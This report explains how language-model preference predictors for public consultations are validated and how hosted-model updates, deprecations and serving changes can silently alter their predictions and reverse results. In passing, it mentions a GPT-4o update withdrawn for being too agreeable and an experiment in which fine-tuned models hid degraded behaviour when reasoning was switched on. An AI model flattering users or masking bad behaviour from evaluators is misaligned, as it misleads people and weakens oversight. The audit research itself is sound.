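# Re-auditing language models that predict stakeholder approval after a hosted model changes

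## What a preference predictor does and what an audit of it shows

Cities, companies and international bodies sometimes ask a large group of people an open question and then need a short list of statements or rules that represents the answers. Ordinary voting suits this task badly because it needs a fixed set of options, and the best statement for a group may be one that no participant has written. Some consultations therefore use a language model to estimate how people would judge statements they have never seen. A preference predictor is such a model together with its prompt and settings. It takes a statement and what one person has told the organisers, and returns a number that estimates how much that person would approve of the statement. The organisers can then compare hundreds of drafts without asking the participants about each one.

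An auditor usually checks a predictor's ratings by hiding some of people's real answers from it (the held-out ratings), having it predict them, and measuring how far the predictions miss. However, many predictors run on a model hosted by a company, and companies change their models, so an audit can describe a predictor that nobody uses any more.

### Generative social choice

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) presents the most fully worked-out design. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, normally takes the list of options as given. Fish and colleagues drop that assumption and let an algorithm send two kinds of query to a language model. A generative query returns a new statement that a group of participants should like. A discriminative query returns one participant's predicted approval of one statement. The preference predictor handles the discriminative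 queries.

The algorithm builds its selection, the slate, one statement at a time. Suppose there are 100 participants and room for five statements, so each statement should represent 20 people. In the first round, the algorithm ranks the predicted approvals for each statement from highest to lowest and adds the statement whose 20th approval is highest to the slate. It then sets aside the 20 people with the highest predicted approval of that statement, since it now represents them. The next round repeats the search among the remaining 80 people, and so on.

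Fish and colleagues prove that, with perfect queries, the slate satisfies a condition they call balanced justified representation. The condition holds if 20 people can be assigned to each statement so that no group of 20 or more all rate some other statement at or above some level while all rating their assigned statements below that level. The other statement can be any statement, including one that nobody has proposed.

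Real predictors make errors, and *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) shows how those errors weaken the representation guarantee. If no prediction is off by more than β points and the generative queries are perfect, a group can still have a grievance, but its members' assigned statements cannot all fall more than 2β points below the level in question. An error of one point on a six-point scale can thus weaken the guarantee by two points. The paper also presents a working system, PROSE (Proportional Slate Engine), which limits the slate by its total number of words and needs only free text about each participant.

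Other systems also contain preference predictors. The Habermas Machine drafts a joint statement for a discussion group. As *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes it, one model writes perhaps 32 candidates, and a second model predicts how much each member would agree with each of them. A voting rule then picks the winner from the predicted rankings. *Habermolt* (2026) gives each person an AI representative that writes and ranks statements.

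### One discriminative query, step by step

Fish and colleagues tried their method on abortion policy. On 8 and 9 August 2024 they surveyed 100 US residents through Prolific, a platform for recruiting study participants. Participants answered four open questions and summed up their position in three sentences. They then rated how well each of five example statements captured their view, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"), and explained each rating in writing. A discriminative query turns these responses into a prediction.

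1. The system prompt, which sets the model's general task, describes a text completion system that helps a user fill out an opinion survey. It asks for the answer the user would most likely give next.
2. The main prompt lists the open questions with this person's answers, word for word.
3. Next come the example statements with the person's own ratings and explanations. They give the model worked examples of how this person uses the scale. One participant may reserve a 6 for perfect agreement while another hands it out freely.
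4. The last question contains the new statement and the seven permitted answers.
5. The model's reply comes down to a single digit. The program does not simply take the likeliest digit. It reads off the probability p that the model assigns to each one and computes the average, 0·p(0) + 1·p(1) + … + 6·p(6).

If the model gives probability 0.2 to a rating of 3, 0.5 to a 4 and 0.3 to a 5, the predicted approval is the weighted average, 4.1. Without averaging, the predictions would be whole numbers, so many participants would tie and the algorithm would have no good way to decide which 20 to set aside. Because the average requires the model's probabilities, the query works only as long as the provider lets users see them.

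PROSE has no example ratings to work from, and its discriminative query is quite different. Boehmer and colleagues had noticed that language models tend to rate short, generic statements too favourably, so they call the model twice, once for agreement (how far the user would agree with the statement) and once for specificity (how many details of the user's opinion the statement contains), each on a scale from 1 to 6. The final score is agreement minus a penalty of (6 − specificity)/5. For example, a statement with agreement 5 and specificity 3.5 scores 4.5.

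### Two validations against real answers

To test their predictor, Fish and colleagues removed one of a participant's five ratings from the prompt, kept the other four, and had OpenAI's model GPT-4o predict the missing one. They did this for every participant and every statement, which gave 500 predictions. Among all pairs of predictions whose real ratings differed, the predictions were in the same order as the ratings 86.7% of the time, with tied predictions counted as half. A predictor that always returned the same number would score 50%. The mean absolute error was 0.93, a little under one step on the seven-point scale.

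A predictor could do well on such a test just by learning that some statements are popular or that some people rate generously. Fish and colleagues checked for both. Accuracy was 83.3% when the two ratings concerned the same statement and 87.4% when they came from the same participant. The lower figure deserves more prominence than the paper gives it, because the algorithm compares people on a single statement when it decides whom a new statement represents.

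The five example statements were also fairly easy to tell apart. Each expressed a distinct position, and the predictor rarely got the order wrong when the real ratings differed by more than one step. A live run involves finer distinctions. Three of the five statements on the final slate were pro-choice, and people in every group rated those three similarly. The 86.7% figure is least informative about how well the predictor orders statements this similar. The 500 predictions also cover only 100 people and five statements, so the sampling error is larger than it would be for 500 independent observations.

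Boehmer and colleagues used votes instead of ratings, taken from a public consultation on improvements to the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky. The consultation ran on Polis, a platform where participants post comments and vote on other people's. Of the consultation's 2,031 users, 51 had cast at least five upvotes and five downvotes on comments they had not written. For each of these 51 users, the researchers drew five upvoted and five downvoted comments at random, ran the discriminative query on all ten, and compared the average results for the two groups. The upvoted comments had the higher average for 84% of the users (confidence interval 72.5% to 92.1%).

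This test is easier to pass than the first, because a user counts as a success even if the predictor misjudges several of the ten comments, as long as the averages are in the right order. The two results, 84% and 86.7%, are also not directly comparable, because one is a share of users and the other is a share of pairs of ratings. The 51 users were among the most active voters in the consultation, and they may be easier or harder to predict than less active voters.

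In the same validation, Boehmer and colleagues tested a second predictor, which they needed for judging their finished slates because PROSE's own query would have favoured PROSE. The second predictor also runs on GPT-4o, but the model must reason through four written steps before giving a score. Like PROSE's query, it got 84% of the 51 users right, meaning that it scored their upvoted comments higher on average than their downvoted ones. However, the gaps between those two averages correlated at only 0.13 between the predictors across users. Both predictors put the averages in the right order for 39 users, exactly one did for eight, and neither did for the remaining four.

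Boehmer and colleagues welcome the low correlation because it makes the second predictor a more independent judge, but it also gives an auditor reason for concern. Two predictors built on the same model passed the same test with the same score, yet their estimates of how strongly people felt differed widely. Some of that disagreement must be noise, because there were only ten votes per user. Even so, a score of 84% both before and after a change is weak evidence that a predictor still gives the same predictions.

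### What an audit can measure

Ordering accuracy is the natural place to start, because stretching or squeezing the whole rating scale changes none of the choices that Fish and colleagues' process makes, so only the order of the predictions matters. An auditor should still report ordering accuracy separately for pairs of predictions about the same statement and pairs about the same person, and should include statements as similar to each other as the real candidates will be. Comparing the model with other people also helps, and is more informative than comparing it with chance. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026) made this comparison by presenting pairs of life stories to the newer model GPT-5.4 and a sample of Americans. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. However, the model was choosing for itself, not predicting a particular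 individual's choice, so the result does not validate a preference predictor.

A predictor is well calibrated if, among the cases where it predicts about 4, the real ratings average about 4. Fish and colleagues grouped the predictions by the rating people had actually given and found that the average prediction in each group roughly matched that rating. An audit should also group them by prediction, because organisers see only the predictions in use. The absolute values matter more for PROSE than for the earlier algorithm, because PROSE adds a statement only when enough people's predicted approval reaches a fixed level. The bias towards short, generic statements is a calibration error that an average over all statements can hide.

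An average over all people can also hide poor predictions for one group. In the abortion survey, about 15 of the 100 participants preferred the example statement that abortion should be illegal. Suppose a predictor ordered the ratings of 15 such people no better than chance and those of the other 85 correctly 94% of the time. The average, with each person counted equally, would be 87.4%, the same as the within-person accuracy that Fish and colleagues report. Nothing indicates that their predictor failed in this way, but the average can't rule it out, and a group of that size has a claim to most of one statement on a slate of five. Both teams name bias against groups or viewpoints as a risk to address before such systems are used for serious decisions. An audit therefore needs to measure the error for each group that the consultation is supposed to represent, with enough people in each group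 to estimate it.

None of these measures shows whether the system picked the statements it would have picked from people's real ratings, which is what the commissioner of a consultation most wants to know. The direct test is to have participants rate the whole pool of candidates, run the selection once on the predictions and once on the real ratings, and compare the results. The selected statements need not match word for word, since two nearly identical statements may serve the same people equally well. A better test is whether, under the real ratings, a large enough group prefers some candidate, in the sense defined above, to what it got. Boehmer and colleagues ran this check on 100 sampled candidates per dataset, but with ratings from their second predictor instead of from people. For Bowling Green, 5% of the candidates were preferred in this way when PROSE chose the slate, against 13%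 to 37% for the four methods they compared it with.

Fish and colleagues showed their slate to a fresh sample of 100 US residents and assigned 20 of them to each statement so that the average rating was as high as possible. Of these people, 84 said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally" (this figure is unrelated to the 84% from Bowling Green). The largest group with a grievance had five members, short of the necessary 20, but the only alternatives checked were the statements on one rival slate. GPT-4o generated that rival slate in a single step, without any discriminative queries, and it did nearly as well. With the rival slate, 78 people gave their statement one of the top two ratings, and the mean rating was 5.15, compared with 5.31 for the slate from Fish and colleagues. People's satisfaction with a slate is worth knowing, but it is a weak test of the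 predictor because a slate can please people even when the predictions contributed little to it.

### Which model the numbers belong to

Every figure above holds for one model, one prompt, one population and one date. The two predictors from Bowling Green show how much the results depend on the prompt alone. In an earlier edition of their paper, Fish and colleagues used an older version of GPT-4, with a survey about chatbot personalisation and a five-level scale. When they switched to GPT-4o and the topic of abortion, they validated the predictor again. Testing a predictor against Americans' ratings of abortion statements in August 2024 does not show how well it would predict Kentucky residents' ratings of statements about road repairs. The model is the hardest of the four to keep constant, because the auditor usually does not own it.

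GPT-4o is a hosted model, which means that it runs on OpenAI's servers and users reach it through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. It is also closed, so OpenAI does not publish its weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine its output. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, store them and run the model on suitable hardware.

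Each API request contains an identifier, the name of the model the user wants. Some identifiers are aliases, which the provider may point to newer models. Others belong to snapshots, versions that the provider describes as fixed and that often have a date in their names. Pinning means calling a snapshot by its own identifier. For example, `gpt-4o` is an alias, and `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` is a snapshot. According to a user's listing in *Deprecation notice*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, the alias points to that snapshot, while the later `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` has no alias. Mixing up the two kinds of name causes confusion. In another post in the same thread, a user points out that OpenAI had announced the end of an alias, `gpt-4-turbo`, without listing the snapshot behind it, and asks whether the snapshot would be retired too.

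Boehmer and colleagues name their snapshot, `gpt-4o-2024-11-20`, but Fish and colleagues write only "GPT-4o". The candidates are the two snapshots dated before their survey and, if they ran some of the predictions months later, the November 2024 snapshot as well. The shutdown dates in the table come from OpenAI's *Deprecations* page as of August 2026 and from the later list OpenAI maintained in November.

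| Snapshot | Shutdown date in the API | Validation that used it |
|---|---|---|
| `gpt-4o-2024-05-13` | 23 October 2026 | possibly Fish and colleagues |
| `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` | 14 January 2027 | possibly Fish and colleagues |
| `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` | 14 January 2027 | Boehmer and colleagues; possibly Fish and colleagues |

These dates apply only to the API. In January, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from the ChatGPT app on 13 February but left the API unchanged, so a model's reported retirement may not affect a consultation.

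In early December 2026 an auditor can still repeat the PROSE validation on the model that Boehmer and colleagues used, but only by requesting that snapshot by name. A request to plain `gpt-4o` would run the test on a different snapshot, and the output would look normal. The validation by Fish and colleagues is harder to repeat, because an auditor could try both surviving snapshots but would not know whether either had produced the 86.7%. After 14 January 2027 nobody will be able to repeat either validation through the standard API. The human data will remain available for longer, since Fish and colleagues have published their participants' full responses and the Bowling Green votes are public. Anyone can therefore use the same people's answers to test a newer model, such as `gpt-6-luna`, which OpenAI recommends as the replacement. That test would be the first audit of a new predictor and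 would not show whether the old figures were right.

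## Evidence that hosted models change after they are audited

When a provider shuts down a snapshot, users usually find out because their requests fail. A change is harder to notice when the identifier keeps working and only the output shifts. Researchers have recorded such shifts since 2023, but mostly on tasks quite unlike predicting approval. The closest cases come from studies in which a language model answers survey questions in the role of a described person.

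### Simulated survey respondents in 2023

In 2023 a team of political scientists tested whether ChatGPT could stand in for the respondents of an opinion poll. They took 7,530 people from the 2016 and 2020 rounds of the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, and described each person's age, gender, race, education, income, marital status, party, ideology and interest in politics. They then prompted GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer as each person described and rate 16 social and political groups on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). They ran this 30 times per person, which produced about 3.6 million ratings. The set-up resembles a preference predictor because the model returns a number for one person's attitude, but the prompt contained only survey categories and nothing that the person had written.

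To check whether the results would last, the team ran a simpler version of the prompt in April, June and July 2023. The June ratings differed little from those in April. Two ratings that were 10 points apart in April were on average about 9.3 points apart in June, a change the team could not distinguish from random variation. By July the ratings had moved substantially towards the middle of the scale, and the coldest had risen more than the warmest had fallen. OpenAI had upgraded the default version of GPT-3.5 Turbo on 25 June, between the second and third runs, and had promised to keep the older version available until September.

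Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, calls it product drift when a provider replaces, redirects or removes the model behind an identifier. In version drift, the provider serves the same model differently, for example with changed infrastructure, safety filters or default settings. Either kind can be a silent update, which the provider does not publicly tie to a named version and a date. The July shift was probably product drift. It was not silent, since OpenAI had announced the upgrade, but the team still could not find out what in the new version had moved the ratings towards the middle.

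Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a range of tasks, including 1,506 multiple-choice questions from US opinion polls. The March version of GPT-4 answered 97.6% of these questions, but the June version answered only 22.1% and tended to reply that an AI has no personal opinions. GPT-3.5 still answered almost all of them, but 27% of its answers changed between versions. Repeating the questions with the same version changed only 2.8% of the answers for March and 7.0% for June, so randomness explains little of the difference.

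Chen and colleagues queried two openly dated snapshots that OpenAI offered side by side, so these results do not show a silent update. All of these differences would have reached users of the alias when OpenAI moved it to the June version, but not users who had pinned the March snapshot. The questions also asked for the model's own opinion, not a prediction of anyone else's.

Two of their other results are still useful to an auditor. On questions from a US medical exam, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by only 0.8 percentage points between the versions, yet 27.9% of its answers changed. The newer version corrected many old mistakes but made slightly more new ones. On programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran as submitted fell from 52% to 10% because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks. Once the researchers removed these marks, 70% of the June programs passed, compared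 with 52% of the March ones. A preference predictor could fail in the same way if a new version added words around the single digit that the software expects, even if its predictions had become more accurate.

Other evidence from that period is mixed. *ChatLog* (2023), which tracked ChatGPT's test scores over several months, reports that they changed in steps, notably from March to April and from June to July 2023. The second step came in the same interval as the shift in the thermometer ratings. ChatGPT's score for recognising emotions in text rose from 24.9% in June to 28.9% in July, then fell to 25.1% by September. But *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) cites an experiment in which GPT-3.5 Turbo filled in a personality questionnaire every two weeks for about four months, and its scores stayed stable although the period spanned two versions. A new version can therefore change one measure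 but not another, so an auditor cannot infer from a stable score on one task that a predictor is stable too.

### Simulated respondents across later versions

An update can also change the predictions for one group more than for another. In *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2025) had three named versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, from June 2023, November 2023 and January 2024, rate how harmful 160 claims could be. Each version rated the claims once in the role of a man and once in the role of a woman. For claims about abortion, the simulated men's average rating changed by 1.25 points between the first two versions, while the simulated women's changed by 0.11 points, which is within the noise. For claims about illegal immigration, the simulated men's average rating rose by 0.39 points across the three versions, while the simulated women's fell by 1.05.

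Neumann and colleagues also collected ratings from real men and women, so readers can see whether the updates brought the model closer to people. The table shows how far each version overstated (+) or understated (−) the real difference between women's and men's ratings.

| Claims about | June 2023 | November 2023 | January 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +1.14 | +0.10 | +0.32 |
| Illegal immigration | +0.56 | −0.56 | −0.37 |
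| LGBTQ issues | +0.51 | −0.72 | −0.15 |

The November update almost removed the error on abortion, but on the other two topics it turned an exaggerated gender gap into one that was too small. By January none of the three errors was statistically significant. An auditor who used the errors measured in June to correct the November predictions would have adjusted them in the wrong direction on two of the three topics. The study is limited evidence about preference predictors because it concerns perceived harm, not approval, and simulates men and women in general rather than particular individuals.

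*Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) tested much newer models on a survey in which 263 Lithuanian employees had answered 68 questions about their performance, engagement and attitudes to change at work. For 100 of these employees, each model received eleven facts, such as age, education and position, and had to answer as that person. The researchers scored each simulated sample from 0 to 1 for its resemblance to the real one, based on factors including the spread of answers to each question, the correlations between questions and the differences between groups. The real answers of the same 100 people scored 0.886.

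The comparison covered ten product lines, such as Anthropic's Opus models. In eight of them, the newest release scored lower than the newest one in the researchers' previous audit. One line's score was unchanged and another's rose. Five of the eight declines exceeded the sampling noise, but the gain did not. GPT-6 Luna, the recommended replacement for GPT-4o, scored 0.62, while the older gpt-5.4-mini scored 0.74.

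The evidence for these declines is weaker than it looks. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė added the comparison after seeing their first results, and three of the ten model lines changed in size as well as version. Of the other seven lines, six changed in score and five of those declined, which could easily happen by chance (p = 0.22). Much of the drop from gpt-5.4-mini to GPT-6 Luna comes from one unstable part of the score, and without that part the drop shrinks from 0.12 to 0.03. The results are good reason not to assume that a newer model simulates people at least as well as its predecessor, but they do not show that newer models are generally worse.

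Some replacements change almost nothing. The same paper tests what it calls decision models, which return a probability for every point on a rating scale, much like the discriminative query in the abortion study. After rounding, 98% of the answers from one of these models, Decider v1, matched those from its successor, v1.1. Both were 8% worse at predicting each person's actual answers than the answer frequencies of other respondents. An audit of v1 would have described v1.1 well, including its failure to beat that benchmark.

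An auditor also has to know how much a model's answers vary when the model has not changed. The earlier audit by the same researchers, *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), sent 30 profiles to each of 31 models 20 times. It measured consistency with the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 if nearly all variation in the answers comes from differences between the simulated people rather than from repeating the request. The median was 0.87, compared with 0.78 in published data on real people who took a survey twice. However, gpt-5.4-mini reached only 0.67, and the least consistent model reached 0.52. A difference between two audits that clearly indicates change in one model may therefore be ordinary variation in another.

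None of these studies tests a predictor of individuals' approval against held-out ratings and then repeats the test after an update under the same identifier. The comparisons with real people by Neumann and colleagues and by Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė come closest, but both concern openly named versions. The evidence below comes from other tasks and applies to preference predictors only by analogy.

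### One snapshot audited a year apart

Facchini provides the most direct evidence that a pinned snapshot may not stay fixed. The audit gave each model a hypothetical investment decision. The model read a short start-up pitch with the founder's name and university, then replied whether it would invest and how many euros. The pitch stayed the same within each comparison. Names signalled the founder's gender and one of six origins, and the university was either elite (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or less prestigious but in the same country. Each model judged all 216 resulting profiles 25 times, for 5,400 calls per run.

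Facchini ran the audit on 14 September 2025 with four models, on 14 September 2026 with six, and on 18 and 19 October 2026 with six models and six different pitches. These runs took 248,400 calls over 13 months. Only one of the four original models, OpenAI's dated snapshot `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14`, was still available under the same identifier after a year. The wording of the saved prompts is identical in both years.

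The paper expresses each effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the amounts vary. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small. In September 2025 the snapshot gave founders from elite universities €16,950 more on average than other founders, with a standard deviation of about €36,000, so d was 0.47. A year later the difference was €12,966 and d was 0.37.

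| Effect on the amount invested (d) | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Female founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French name (vs White American) | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Han Chinese name | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Kurdish name | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Latinx name | 0.09 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| Roma name | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
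| University in China (vs US) | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| University in the UK (vs US) | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

Eight of the nine effects were closer to zero in September 2026 than a year before. A joint test of all nine gave p = 0.005, so if none had really changed, differences at least this large would arise about once in 200 repetitions. None of the nine effects differed detectably between the second audit and the October run five weeks later, which also supports a real change over the year. The elite premium changed about ten times as much over the year as over the five weeks. But the effects for female founders and for Latinx and Kurdish names changed about as much over the five weeks as over the year, so their yearly change may be ordinary variation.

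It is much less certain which effects changed. Each run contains 5,400 responses but only 36 founder names, and responses about the same name tend to resemble one another. If responses are treated as independent, the fall in the elite premium and the disappearance of the premium for French names are both significant, even after correcting for testing nine effects at once. If the analysis is done by name instead, no single effect is significant after the correction (p = 0.585 for the elite premium and 0.131 for French names). Comparing origins requires the stricter method because each name has only one origin. For the elite premium, that method is cautious because every name appears with both kinds of university. The data rule out a fall of 0.2 or more in the elite premium. If the response-level figures are correct, an auditor who relied on the 2025 figures would therefore have been roughly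 right about the elite premium but quite wrong about French names.

The evidence has two further weaknesses. First, the software used in 2025 did not save the model name that the provider returns with each response, and OpenAI's usage records no longer go back that far, so the only evidence that the 2025 answers came from this snapshot is the code that requested it. Second, Facchini formulated the hypothesis after collecting both rounds of data, and therefore presents the result as consistent with the theory, not as confirmation of it.

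The cause is also unknown. Facchini interprets the change as version drift but acknowledges that a hidden replacement of the model could also explain the outputs. Monitoring of OpenAI's endpoints in 2025 found no change, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the result, because more than eight months of the year between the two audits fell in 2026. For users of a pinned snapshot, large changes are probably uncommon, but moderate ones can't be ruled out.

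### Changes within five weeks

The October repeats covered four other models whose identifiers had not changed since September. Those from DeepSeek and Mistral showed no change that remained after correction. The elite premium of OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol appeared to halve, from d = 0.34 to 0.17, but this difference disappears under the stricter analysis. The premium had also risen within the September run, from 0.27 in the first half to 0.42 in the second. Facchini reasonably treats this model as unstable rather than changed.

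The change in Anthropic's claude-fable-5-1 is harder to dismiss. Its elite premium rose from 0.71 to 0.88, and the increase remained significant with the name as the unit of analysis and after correction for nine effects (p = 0.009). Correcting further for the five models repeated under the same identifier would raise the p-value to 0.045, still just under the usual threshold. The model offered exactly €420,000 in 4.7% of its responses in September and 28.2% in October. Facchini used the same code and settings both times, and Anthropic returned the same model name.

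Statistically, this is stronger evidence of a change in a single effect than anything in the year-long comparison. But Facchini repeated each model only once, so we can't tell how much two runs of an unchanged Claude would normally differ. In the October run, the first fifth of the responses took 48 minutes and the rest took 18. The service may have changed during the run, or the difference in speed may have had nothing to do with the answers. Several repeats on different days would have helped to separate these possibilities.

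*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a second case of change over a short period. Researchers tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same API model name, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The provider could point that name to newer versions, so the result is a reason for caution about aliases but little evidence about snapshots. Kaplan also points out that no published study of behavioural change in deployed models reports the smallest change its measurements could detect.

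### When a successor takes over

A consultation that runs long enough has to move to a new model. Of the four models Facchini audited in September 2025, two had been retired within a year, and a third was no longer available on the platform Facchini had used. OpenAI will shut down the fourth, the GPT-4.1 snapshot, on 14 January 2027. Facchini compared each model with the successor its provider offered in September 2026.

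| Provider | Original and successor | Elite premium in euros | Elite premium as d |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-4.1 → gpt-5.6-sol | 12,966 → 24,987 | 0.37 → 0.34 |
| Google | gemini-2.0-flash → gemini-3.7-flash | 32,141 → 21,051 | 0.42 → 0.41 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.1 → DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31,421 → 75,055 | 0.24 → 0.77 |
| Mistral | mistral-large-2411 → mistral-large-2512 | 24,084 → 19,691 | 0.23 → 0.51 |

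In all four pairs, the nine effects taken together differed between the original and the successor. For the elite premium alone, only DeepSeek's change remained significant after correction for all the tests in the four pairs. Facchini audited OpenAI's two models on the same day. In the other three pairs, the two audits were a year apart, so some of the difference may come from changes in how the providers served the models.

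The premium in euros and the premium measured by d often change differently. Mistral's premium fell in euros but more than doubled as measured by d, because the new model's amounts varied much less (their standard deviation dropped from €106,000 to €39,000). With OpenAI's models, the premium nearly doubled in euros while d hardly changed. Similarly, if a new preference predictor's ratings vary less, the standardised gap between two groups can grow while the gap in rating points shrinks. An auditor should therefore report both gaps.

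In DeepSeek's successor, the bias toward elite founders appeared mainly in who received funding rather than in how much they received. The older model had funded elite founders slightly more often than others (a gap of 7 percentage points) and had given those it funded about €30,400 more. In the newer model, the gap in the funding rate was 33 points, while funded elite founders received only about €9,400 more than other funded founders. An auditor who checked only the amounts given to funded founders would have concluded that the bias had mostly gone. PROSE's combined score could hide a similar shift, so it makes sense to test agreement and specificity separately.

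The elite premium, however, was positive in all 16 runs with the original pitch. In Facchini's third experiment, six models each judged six pitches, from logistics software to a marketplace for children's clothes, and the premium held up after correction in 33 of the 36 model-pitch combinations. All three exceptions came from gpt-5.6-sol. The size of the premium was far less stable across models. Among the other five models, the largest premium was between 1.6 and 2.7 times the smallest, depending on the pitch. Some of that variation could reflect the time of the run, because the pitches always ran in the same order.

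Facchini concludes from this that language models in general share the bias, but that a measurement of it applies only to one model at one date. That is plausible for a preference so widespread in the models' training data, but it is an open question whether it applies to a predictor's errors. The tendency to rate short, generic statements too favourably might well persist in successor models, but evidence from Neumann and colleagues indicates that the errors for a particular group can change direction between two versions of the same model.

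### Changes that providers have confirmed

Providers acknowledge both kinds of change. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too agreeable. Such a model is a concern for a consultation because it might also overestimate how readily other people agree. The incident is not evidence that predicted approvals rose, since flattering a user is a different task from predicting a third person's rating. The update would have affected a consultation only if it had reached the identifier that the organisers were calling, and a fault in the ChatGPT app would not necessarily reach a dated snapshot in the API.

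Anthropic's infrastructure faults of 2025 are closer to version drift. They arose in the systems that served the Claude models, not from a decision to replace them. Pinning a model version offers little protection against such faults because it only controls which model is used. If a fault affects only some requests, it can affect an audit and a live consultation a few days apart to different degrees.

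Routine operations can have similar effects. Facchini reports that, according to OpenAI's documentation, the company changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year, which can alter the output of an unchanged model. Anthropic promises that its fixed versions will stay the same, but the promise does not cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings. On 1 July 2026 it returned its Fable 5 model to service with the same weights and a new safety filter. Google, by contrast, changed the model itself in October 2026, when it redirected requests for gemini-3.7-flash to a newer model. Providers usually publish the date of such a replacement, but they do not publish dates for most changes in serving. No document that Facchini examined records a change to the GPT-4.1 snapshot or to claude-fable-5-1 between the audits.

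Kaplan trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model that can reason step by step before it answers, on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. Kaplan tested the copies for self-interested behaviour and compliance with harmful requests. With reasoning switched on, their answers looked normal even when three quarters of the training advice had been harmful, but the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share grew when reasoning was switched off. The experiment did not involve predicted opinions, but it shows that two users of identical weights can get different behaviour because of one setting. If an organiser leaves the reasoning setting at its default, the provider decides which behaviour the consultation gets.

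## How a model change can reverse a consultation result

A change in a preference predictor affects a consultation only if it alters which statements the organisers select. That depends on how the change is spread across people and statements, and on the rule that turns predictions into a result, more than on the size of the change. For example, changing six predictions out of 200 can reverse the result even when raising all of them by half a point would not.

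### Shifts that affect everyone

An update that raises every predicted approval by the same amount changes neither the organisers' ranking of statements by average approval nor the slate that Fish and colleagues' process selects.

A model update can reverse the result if organisers count everyone whose predicted rating is above a fixed level as approving. In an invented example, that level is 4 on a scale from 0 to 6. A divisive statement has predicted ratings of 5 from 50 people and 1 from another 50. A compromise has predicted ratings of 5 from 40 people, 3.8 from 30 and 1 from 30. The divisive statement wins by 50 approvals to 40. If an update adds 0.3 to every prediction, the 30 people at 3.8 move above 4 and the compromise wins by 70 to 50. The compromise has the higher average rating both before and after the update.

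An update can also change how much of the scale the model uses. In the Lithuanian survey data of Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, people chose an endpoint of the scale in 27% of their answers, while the median text-generating model did so in 3%. The newest models' answers were also less spread out than those of older models (a median of 0.46 of the human spread, against 0.56), but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. If a predictor moves its ratings towards the middle, fewer of them reach a high approval level. If it lowers only the highest ratings, even a ranking by average can change. Suppose half the participants rate one statement 6 and half rate it 1, for an average of 3.5, while everyone rates another statement 3.3. A new version that predicts 5 instead of 6 lowers the first statement's average to 3.0, which puts the second statement ahead.

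A general rise in agreement may not be the same for every statement. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė queried GPT-6 Luna through two interfaces, one that returns text and one that returns a probability for each point on the scale. The model's tendency to agree exceeded that of real people by 0.53 standard deviations with the text interface and 1.48 with the probability interface. Most of the excess with the probability interface came from statements worded in the opposite direction to the rest, such as "I usually resist new ideas". The prompts also differed, and the researchers could not confirm that both interfaces used the same weights. In a consultation, such a shift could favour proposals phrased as objections.

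### A shift confined to one group

In another invented example, a consultation has 100 participants, 60 in group A and 40 in group B. The organisers will adopt whichever of two statements, X or Y, has more predicted approvals. A model update then lowers predicted approval of X in group B from 80% to 65% and changes nothing else.

| Predicted approvals | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
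| X before the update | 30 (50%) | 32 (80%) | 62 |
| X after the update | 30 (50%) | 26 (65%) | 56 |
| Y before and after | 42 (70%) | 16 (40%) | 58 |

X wins by 62 to 58 before the update and loses by 56 to 58 after it, although only six of the 200 predictions have changed. If all six were right before, overall accuracy falls by 3 percentage points, which an audit may be too small to detect, and accuracy for group B on statement X falls by 15 points. If all six were wrong before, overall accuracy rises by 3 points and the update may have corrected the result, so the reversal alone is not enough to tell which version to trust.

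A reversed result also doesn't show that the model has changed. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) compared two independent answers from the same simulated person. With the baseline methods on one model, the answers fell on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint in 14.9% to 18.1% of cases. Real people who answered twice, ten days apart, switched sides in 8.1% of cases. If each of the 200 predictions in the example independently had a 15% chance of switching, Y would win about a quarter of the time. A query that averages over the model's probabilities should be steadier than one that takes a single answer.

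Random switches mostly cancel out in a large consultation. With 10,000 participants and the same percentages, X would lead by 400 approvals, and independent switches at that rate would almost never overturn that lead. The fall in group B would still reverse the result, because it moves the group's predictions in the same direction. Recruiting more people therefore reduces the effect of random switches, but not the effect of a shift in one group.

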